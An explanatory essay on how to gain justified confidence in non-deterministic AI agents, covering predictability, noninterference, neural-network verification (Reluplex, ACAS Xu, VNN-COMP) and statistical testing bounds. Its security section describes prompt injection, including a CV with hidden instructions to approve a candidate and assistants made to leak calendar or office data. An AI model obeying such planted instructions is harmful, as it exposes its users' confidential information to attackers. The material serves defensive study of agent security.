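# Verifying that non-deterministic AI agents behave predictably before trusting them with security-critical tasks

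## What "predictable" means for a system that can act differently each time

An AI agent is a computer system in which a learned model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools over many steps. Agents write code, answer customers and handle office correspondence, and organisations increasingly want to give them passwords, private records and the power to change things. Engineers came to trust conventional software with such access partly because somebody wrote down its rules, which others could read, test and sometimes prove theorems about. Nobody wrote down the rules a learned model follows, and the same agent can do different things on two runs of the same task. The young field of verifying such agents borrows from formal methods (the mathematical analysis of programs), reliability statistics and computer security. Its central problem is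 what evidence could justify trusting an agent with something that matters.

A law firm might use an agent to read confidential files and write emails. The agent has a folder of client documents, an inbox and two tools, one that opens a file and one that sends a message. When a lawyer types "tell the other side when we can meet", the agent looks through the inbox and the folder, then drafts and sends a reply. The firm requires that nothing confidential reach anyone without clearance for it, but it is much harder to show that the agent meets this requirement than to state it roughly.

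The model at the centre of this agent only turns text into text. It computes probabilities for the next fragment of text (a token), the software running it picks one, and the process repeats. When the resulting text is a request to send an email, ordinary software around the model, called the harness, executes the request and feeds the result back in as new text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that a test of "an agent" is always a test of harness and model together. The same model in a harness that can only send email to colleagues is a different agent, with different risks. The division also matters because the harness is conventional code and can be analysed by conventional means. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) bases a verification method on this division. The method relies on only one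 fact about the model, which is that the harness can intercept every tool request before it takes effect.

### Where the variation comes from

Most of the visible variation comes from random sampling. The software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs can diverge at any word. Small differences in computer arithmetic can have the same effect even with random sampling off. The agent's surroundings also change, as when someone adds a file to the folder or the mail server times out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts even changes that preserve meaning among these, such as a new date format or a renamed tool parameter. The people who run the agent also change it when they reword a prompt, alter a tool or upgrade the model. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* presents repeated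 evaluation as the guard against damage from such changes.

These differences accumulate over a task. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent's actions change the world it then observes. One different word in the email agent's second step can lead it to open a different file in the third, and every later step is then based on different material.

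This variation makes test failures hard to interpret. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes tests that pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system, so developers can't tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, random sampling or a temporary problem in the environment. A pass can be just as ambiguous. In *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a self-driving car that avoids hitting a pedestrian only because its randomised route planner happened to pick another path. They argue that a credible safety case has to establish that the system passed because it operated safely. If the law firm's agent answers a hundred requests by email without disclosing confidential material, it may handle such material well, or none of the requests may have involved any.

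### Four things people mean by "predictable"

An agent is *repeatable* if the same input always gives the same output. Suppose the firm removes every source of randomness from the email agent and freezes the contents of its folder. Repeating a request now produces the same email, word for word. If a request leads the agent to attach a client's salary list, the agent will attach the list every time that request is repeated. Repeatability lets a tester reproduce a fault and an investigator reconstruct an incident. It doesn't show how the agent will handle a request that nobody has tried, even one that differs from a familiar request by a comma.

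An agent is *bounded* if certain acts never occur. Suppose the harness blocks email to every address outside the firm. The model may still produce a different draft on each run, some of them useless, but no email leaves the firm. A bound can also stop an agent from doing its job, as it does here, because this agent was supposed to write to the other side.

*Statistical stability* means a known failure rate. Suppose months of records show that one email in a thousand contains a passage it should not, and that this rate changes little from month to month. At 500 emails a day, that is a leak every two days on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without a leak is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61%. Anthropic applies the same calculation to ordinary tasks, where an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. So the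 firm knows its risk quite well but still has no bound, and its estimate holds only as long as requests resemble past ones.

An agent is *self-aware* here if it signals when it is going to fail. The term implies nothing about consciousness. An email agent that flags nine in ten of its bad drafts for human review is useful, but it still sends the tenth. The agent with blocked addresses, by contrast, may never warn anyone. Rabanser and colleagues reserve the word "predictability" for this kind of advance warning. They measure it separately from consistency, robustness and safety, and hold that all four are independent of how capable the agent is.

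A wider definition of predictability is more useful for security. It is the degree to which people can say in advance, with justified confidence, that a behaviour will not occur or how often it will. The goal is then a bound or a known rate, and repeatability and warnings are useful mainly because they help people establish one.

### Chance and open possibility

In formal verification, "stochastic" and "non-deterministic" have different meanings, although people use them as synonyms in everyday speech. A stochastic system's outcomes from the same starting point follow a probability distribution. A non-deterministic system also has more than one possible behaviour from the same starting point, but no probabilities are attached to them, so whoever verifies it has to check every possibility.

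*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model that includes both open choices and chance. In each state, there is an open choice among actions, and chance then determines the next state. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid can head east or southeast from one square. If it heads east, it arrives with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. A strategy is a rule for making the open choices, given everything that has happened so far. A requirement such as "the probability of a leak is at most *p*" holds only if Pr(leak | σ) ≤ *p* for every strategy σ.

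*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) explains that in security models, non-deterministic choices naturally represent whatever an adversary might do, and probabilities represent genuine randomness. The email agent's sampling is random, but its inbox is better treated as non-deterministic, because nobody can put a probability on a stranger writing a particular sentence. Suppose ordinary mail leads to a leak one time in a thousand and one peculiar message leads to a leak half the time. The average leak rate depends on how often the sender chooses to send the peculiar message, so the firm can guarantee only that the rate won't exceed one half.

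An analyst can go further and drop probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, mention this as a normal way to handle a probabilistic system whose exact probabilities are unknown. Metere drops them for the entire language model, treating it as an adversary that may issue any request the harness will accept. The resulting guarantees still hold if the model changes, provided the harness stays the same. However, the analysis counts a behaviour the model would show once in a billion runs the same as one it shows daily, so it may reject an agent that would rarely misbehave.

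### Specifications, soundness and safety properties

Verification requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) represents an agent's plan as a sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and the requirement as a logical formula φ. The verifier decides whether π satisfies φ.

"Nothing confidential may reach anyone without clearance" still has to be turned into such a formula. Clarkson and Schneider offer a rule close to what the law firm might try, which is that the system may not write to the network after reading a file. No run may contain steps *i* < *j* such that step *i* reads a file and step *j* writes to the network. A program can check that mechanically, but the rule is cruder than what the firm wants. It stops the agent from proposing a meeting date after opening a calendar file, and it would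 not stop an agent from sending out a secret that was already in its instructions. Translating the firm's wish into the right formula is a serious weak point, because even a flawless proof is worth little if the rule was mistranslated. Dantas and colleagues, reviewing 38 studies, call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models that translated plain English into a formal planning language got the meaning right in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases.

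The read-then-write rule is a safety property, a requirement that some bad event never happens. Under Clarkson and Schneider's definition, an observer can detect the bad event in finite time, and nothing that happens later can remedy it. One recorded run is therefore enough to expose a violation, and a program monitoring the agent can block the offending step before it happens.

A verification method is sound if everything it declares safe is safe, given its stated assumptions. Sound methods usually err on the side of caution. For the conventional scripts that an agent may call, Metere's method computes a set that contains every effect a script could have on any input, and perhaps some effects it could never have. The script passes only if every effect in the set is permitted, so some harmless scripts fail. Testing is not sound in this sense, because passing a test doesn't show that untested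 inputs are safe. A sound method's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. For example, a sound analysis of the email tool gives no protection if the harness also offers a calendar tool that the analyst left out.

### Noninterference

Confidentiality is not a safety property. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the classic definition, called noninterference, which requires that changing a secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, says that one security domain does not interfere with another if no action in the first can influence the outputs the second later sees. In Clarkson and Schneider's formal version, for every run of the system there must be another possible run with no secret inputs and the same public events.

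Suppose a supplier asks the law firm's agent whether Thursday's meeting still stands, and the agent replies "Could we make it Friday?" The message contains no confidential words. Suppose also that the folder holds a memo about a takeover to be announced on Thursday, and that without the memo the agent would have answered "Thursday is fine". A supplier who understands this learns about the takeover from the choice of day. Inspecting the record of the run cannot settle whether a leak occurred, because that depends on what the agent would have sent had the secret been different. Finkbeiner (2025) explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that requirements about information flow concern the relationship between several executions and cannot be judged from individual ones. Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties.

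In a deterministic system, two runs may be enough to refute noninterference, but confirming it takes an argument about every possible secret. Random variation makes checking harder, because the agent might have proposed Friday by chance. Observational determinism, a strict variant that Finkbeiner describes, requires any two runs with the same public input to look the same to the outsider. An agent that only varies its greetings at random fails this requirement, even though it leaks nothing.

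Looser definitions can accept systems that leak secrets. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice left unspecified. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. But if it picks the secret 98% of the time and each constant 1% of the time, an outsider who takes the output for the secret is right 99% of the time. A probabilistic form of noninterference, which compares how likely each output is, therefore suits language-model agents better. The example also shows that making an agent repeatable can make it less secure, because removing behaviours from a system that meets the policy can leave one that always outputs the secret.

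Full noninterference is also too strict for the law firm. Its agent has to tell the other side when the lawyers are free, and that information comes from a private calendar. Real policies therefore need declassification, the deliberate release of information derived from a secret.

### What an attacker changes

A failure rate measured on ordinary mail applies only when nobody is trying to make the agent fail. In security, an attacker is trying to, and chooses the inputs. The main technique against language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025), gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's screening software to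 approve the candidate.

The title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers can prevent by marking user input as data the database engine must never execute. A language model has no equivalent marking, because it receives instructions and documents as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Training and filtering make attacks less likely to succeed, but designers should rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model and assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow.

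This is now a concern outside the laboratory. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants. Reports of new data-stealing attacks on a widely used office assistant continued in December, including *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

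Randomness helps an attacker who can keep trying. If an injected message works one time in a hundred and each attempt is independent, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated failures may alert the defenders, as David C notes, but only if someone logs the attempts and checks the logs. Repetition doesn't help the defender in the same way, because nobody can take back a secret once an outsider has read it, though a file that an agent deletes by mistake may have a backup.

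An agent may also leak the secret through an action that looks routine. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a since-repaired flaw in which Google's assistant leaked private meeting details by putting them in an ordinary calendar entry. A rule against "suspicious" actions is poorly suited to such cases, because creating calendar entries, like sending emails, is part of the assistant's normal work.

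### Four kinds of evidence

The law firm could look for a mathematical proof, based on a description of the system, that no run violates the specification or, for noninterference, that no set of runs does. Only a proof covers inputs that no one has thought of, and it covers them only as far as the description matches the real system.

An evaluator could run the agent many times and use the results to infer a limit on its failure rate. This covers the whole agent, including the model, and requires no theory of how it works. But the limit holds only for inputs like the ones tested, and Bensalem and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give systematic assurance for agents, because no designer can list every possible failure in advance.

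An agent could be made predictable by having the surrounding software, or harness, block forbidden actions, even though the model itself stays as unpredictable as before. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes monitors that do this by intercepting each tool call before it runs. One difficulty it identifies is that some conditions a monitor needs, such as whether a document contains personal data, are available only as probabilities.

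The firm could also argue from design and process, citing which files the agent can reach, who reviews its messages, how the firm tests updates, and who can switch the agent off. Such an argument usually draws on the other three kinds of evidence and adds human judgement about whether they suffice for a particular use. The reviewers may decide against using the agent. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, it may not be a good use for a language model.

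## Proving a property of a small neural network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

The standard example of a proof about a neural network concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes sensor readings about its own aircraft and a nearby one, the intruder, and outputs one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the proposed replacement, 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).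 It takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and computes a score for each piece of advice, and the system outputs the advice with the lowest score.

These networks involve no random sampling, but testing can't cover every input because the readings vary continuously. Even after engineers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, a fault could still lie between two tested points.

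### What a property looks like

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The property applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, the headings are almost opposite, and the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. For every input in that region, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

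This specification is short and exact because the inputs are physical quantities and the output is five numbers. A few inequalities completely describe the region, even though it contains infinitely many inputs.

Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit computes *z*, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). If *z* is positive, the unit is active and passes *z* on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. For any fixed set of active units, the network's outputs are linear functions of its inputs. The network is therefore made up of linear pieces, of which there can be up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits.

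### How Reluplex decides a property

To check the head-on property, Reluplex searches the region for a counterexample, an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it finds one, the property is false. If it establishes that none exists, it has proved the property for the entire region.

Most of the search consists of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, handles efficiently. The ReLUs aren't linear, because each one bends at zero. Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one, whereas a naive program would try every combination of active and inactive units. Reluplex splits the problem in two only after it has repaired the same unit five times. One branch assumes the unit is active, so *z* ≥ 0 and the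 output equals *z*. The other assumes it is inactive, so *z* ≤ 0 and the output is 0.

Each assumption narrows the range of other variables. If a unit's input must now be positive, the unit must be active and needs no split. If a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the branch is impossible and the program abandons it. In the ACAS Xu experiments, the program often needed to split on only about 10% of the units.

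A network with two ReLUs shows the procedure. Let *x* be the input, and let

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Suppose we ask whether some *x* between 0 and 1 gives an output *y* of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. The output is too small, so Reluplex sets *y* to 0.5, and to keep the sum correct it sets *h*₁ to 0.5. Now the first unit outputs 0.5 although its input is 0, so the program raises that input to 0.5, which makes *x* = 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output of 0 is already right. All the constraints now hold, so the program has found an answer without splitting.

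Proving that no such input exists takes more work. Suppose the property is that *y* never exceeds 1.5 for any *x* between −1 and 1. The two units give four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | What this implies about *x* | Largest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, so *y* = *x* | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 0, so *y* = −*x* | 1 |
| Active | Active | *x* = 0 | 0 |
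| Inactive | Inactive | *x* = 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs.

### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues prove that finding a violation is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly for every network. Their proof shows how to turn a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can test a clause with three parts *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

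1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

This equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all *n* clauses, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when the output can equal *n*. Additional units handle inputs between 0 and 1. A program that could quickly verify any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle. A verifier may still perform well on networks that people actually build, but none is guaranteed to finish in reasonable time on every network.

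### Bound propagation

Newer verifiers mostly begin with a check that takes less computation. They compute a range that is certain to contain every possible output, and if the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. In the two-unit network, *x* lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1 and their sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to show that *y* stays below 1.5, because the calculation treats the two units as independent when both depend on the same *x* and cannot both be large.

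Linear bounds preserve that connection. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, so *h*₁ ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1, which proves the property without examining any cases.

In larger networks the straight lines loosen the bounds at every layer, so the final range may be too wide to prove the property even when it is true. Verifiers then combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. In the small example, even the crude ranges suffice after one split. If *x* is at least 0 the second unit outputs 0, and if *x* is at most 0 the first one does, so *y* is at most 1 either way. The leading tool of this type is alpha-beta-CROWN. According to its developers' description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,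 2026), the program uses numerical optimisation to make its linear bounds as tight as it can, builds the assumptions from each split into the next round of bounds, and runs all this on graphics processors.

### What verifiers could prove in 2017 and in 2026

In 2017 Reluplex took about eight hours in total to prove the head-on property for all 42 networks to which that property applied. Proving another property, about a distant and much slower intruder, took roughly 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle.

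One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. A different counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

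These problems now form one of the easier benchmarks in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. It has 186 ACAS Xu instances, where an instance is one network with one property and a time limit. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. In the main track as a whole, alpha-beta-CROWN came first by correctly settling 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues' report show that size is only part of the difficulty:

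| Networks | Parameters (learned numbers) | Instances | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The vision transformers are tiny, but their design is related to that of language models, and the winner left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved. Many of the image problems also concern a modest property, that one particular picture keeps its label when its pixels change slightly.

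Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN did so once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. ACT, which made ten such errors elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances. These proofs were accepted under the rules because no other tool produced a valid counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, users have to trust that the verifier has no bug that affects its verdict.

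### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Another gap is that most of the proofs assume the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding.

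Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in floating-point arithmetic for speed. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), even an exact verifier proves properties of the theoretical network, not the deployed one, whose results can vary with the hardware and software that run it. An attacker who supplies the network can exploit this by designing behaviour that appears only in a particular deployment and that a verifier will miss if it doesn't model that deployment. An organisation that accepts a network from outside should worry more about such an attack than about accidental rounding errors.

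*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that accidental rounding discrepancies are also large enough to invalidate many safety proofs, and discusses verifying the program code that implements the network instead. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) keeps the proof about real numbers and adds a limit on how far rounding can move the outputs for any input in the region, but this certifies fewer inputs. VNN-COMP faced the same problem in 2026. Its organisers now recompute each counterexample with one fixed version of the software, but acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary may still give different results in other setups.

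### From one decision to a loop

A proof about one piece of advice doesn't show that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision, because each manoeuvre changes the situation and therefore the network's next input. An email agent's actions likewise change what it reads next. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) study this loop in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. Their agent consists of one or more ReLU networks that map the current state of the world to an action. The environment then moves non-deterministically to one of a finite number of possible next states.

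They first prove that reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every such system whether it must eventually reach a given condition. The proof builds a system that imitates an arbitrary computer program, storing the program's memory in the digits of two real numbers. The system reaches its "accept" state exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing showed that whether a program halts is undecidable. The result holds even for an environment with only one possible next state, so it doesn't depend on randomness or open choices. It does depend on numbers with unlimited digits. A physical computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could check them all, but three 32-bit numbers alone have 2⁹⁶ combinations.

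The problem becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues show that this bounded problem is in coNEXPTIME, which means that a program given the right hint can confirm a violation in at most exponential time. They also show that it is PSPACE-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Much of the difficulty comes from requirements that mix "every" and "some", such as "whatever the pilot does now, some next step leads back to safety". If the requirement is only that nothing bad happens in the first *k* steps, the problem is coNP-complete, like proving a property of a single decision.

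Their experiments used VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, each with 100 hidden units. The pilot can respond with any acceleration in a continuous range, which they reduced to three possible values per step. At the start, the intruder was 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which was descending towards it at one of four fixed speeds. They checked whether the two aircraft could be within 100 feet of each other vertically after *k* seconds.

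With the slowest descent, 19.5 feet per second, the verifier proved that the aircraft stayed outside this zone at each of the six one-second steps. At 22.5 feet per second, the verifier found a path into the zone by the third step, even though the network had advised climbing every time. Each additional second tripled the number of subproblems, to 729 at six seconds, and checking the sixth second took between 9 and 13 minutes on eight parallel processes. A version that put everything into one large problem exceeded its two-hour limit in every six-second case. The proofs cover six seconds of flight from a four-foot band of altitudes, but not accelerations between the three chosen ones.

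### Why this does not carry over to language-model agents

Researchers have applied related techniques to small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, and tries to certify its next-token prediction against tiny shifts in the numbers that represent the text. For shifts of size 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with a safety margin of a factor of 1.5, but some of those certificates were false. Raising the factor to 2 removed the false certificates in the tests and lowered the share certified to 40%. These tests are experimental evidence that the method is sound, but they do not prove it. The result also covers only one token, while an email contains hundreds, and today's leading models are far larger than GPT-2.

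Faster computers would not solve the problem of describing the inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of eight tokens. A verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A verifier can handle even an infinite set if the set has a compact description it can reason about, as the head-on region does. People can write such a description for some restricted formats, such as a form with fixed fields, but nobody has one for the emails that strangers might send to a law firm.

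The competition's benchmark on language avoids this difficulty by verifying only a small part of the system. It uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers generate rewordings of a sentence, convert them too, and draw the smallest box that contains all the results. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. In 2026 the best tools settled all 1,080 instances, 662 of which had counterexamples. A successful proof covers neither rewordings that fall outside the box nor the language model that produced the numbers. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, a much smaller role than an agent's.

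Specifying the property is the hardest part of applying this approach to the law firm's agent. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that formal methods need a precise definition of correctness, and that anyone who had one would probably not need a neural network. ACAS Xu is unusual because its networks imitate an existing table and the properties concern distances, angles and scores. For the agent, someone would have to define, in terms of token probabilities, what it means for an email to reveal a takeover. Even ordinary business rules are difficult to formalize, and in an email the same sentence can be harmless or revealing depending on what the recipient knows.

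Noninterference avoids the need to define which sentences are revealing, since it only requires the output to stay the same when the secret changes. Verifiers can check this kind of property by comparing runs. Katz and colleagues did something similar when they used two copies of a network to check whether nearby inputs always give similar outputs, though they succeeded only with small networks. The format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 can also express properties that use the same network more than once. For a small network with one secret input, a verifier could give both copies the same public inputs but different secrets, and look for any difference in the output. For a language model, the secret might be any document in any folder, and the comparison would have to hold over a whole conversation with the outside world. Proofs about such agents have therefore concentrated on the harness,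 the software around the model.

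## Counting failure-free tests: aviation's one-in-a-billion requirement

Proofs about the harness don't cover the model, so most evidence about the whole agent has to come from running it many times and counting the failures. Long before language models existed, engineers worked out how much this kind of counting can establish, mainly because of aircraft.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives makers of large aircraft guidance on catastrophic failure conditions, which normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. Each must have an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. The number comes from a rough calculation made for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth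 of them, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such causes together. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is 10⁻⁹.

The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

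### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose every test fails with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean series unlikely, so evaluators commonly rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

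The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% confidence bound, meaning that if the true failure rate were above it, at least 95% of such test series would have included a failure. The probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound may be different, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the tests.

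Suppose an agent handles 10,000 confidential documents a day and each one gives it a single opportunity to leak.

| Clean tests | Highest leak rate not ruled out | Expected leaks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 10.9 million | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 a year |
| 109 million | 1 in 36.5 million | 1 in ten years |

Three hundred clean tests are compatible with nearly 100 leaks a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one expected leak a year takes about 11 million clean tests, or three years' worth of documents. Even then, an agent whose rate was at the bound would have only a 37% chance of going a year without a leak. If one of the tests produced a leak, reaching the same bound would take about 17 million tests in total.

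Computers can run these tests in parallel, but a person or a program has to judge the results. At a minute per document, human reviewers would need about 180,000 hours, or roughly 100 working years. An automated judge is faster, but if it misses half of all leaks, the bound on the true rate doubles. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* makes the related point that in driving tests, which have no single correct answer, the program that decides whether a response was acceptable is itself safety-critical.

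### Why aviation can't test its way to a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long this kind of testing would take for flight control. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Running a single copy until it first failed would take 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

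The two NASA engineers then examined proposed shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the aviation target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years, because a bug that rarely causes failures takes a long time to detect.

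The other shortcut was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm the independence without the testing that redundancy was meant to avoid. They also cited an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

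The same objection applies to having a second language model check the first one's emails. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that both fail.

The case against brute-force testing is weaker for office agents than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could verify a system that receives one input a month in about 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller processes about ten inputs a second, or 864,000 a day, while the document agent handles 10,000 a day. Its owner may also accept one expected leak a year, which would require about eleven million tests under the 3/*n* rule. That is expensive but possible. The more serious question is whether the rule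 applies to these tests at all.

### How far a clean record reaches

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the user's side. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, how likely is it to run for a further time *t*? They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data) and updates it. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant unknown rate λ, and began with a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ clean hours, the updated belief about λ has the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), so high rates have become implausible. At any given rate the chance of surviving a further time *t* is e^(−λ*t*), and averaging this over the updated belief gives

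P(no failure during the next *t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. If the document agent passes 300 tests without a leak, it has about a 3% chance of getting through the next day's 10,000 documents without one. After 11 million such tests, it has about a 75% chance of going a year without a leak.

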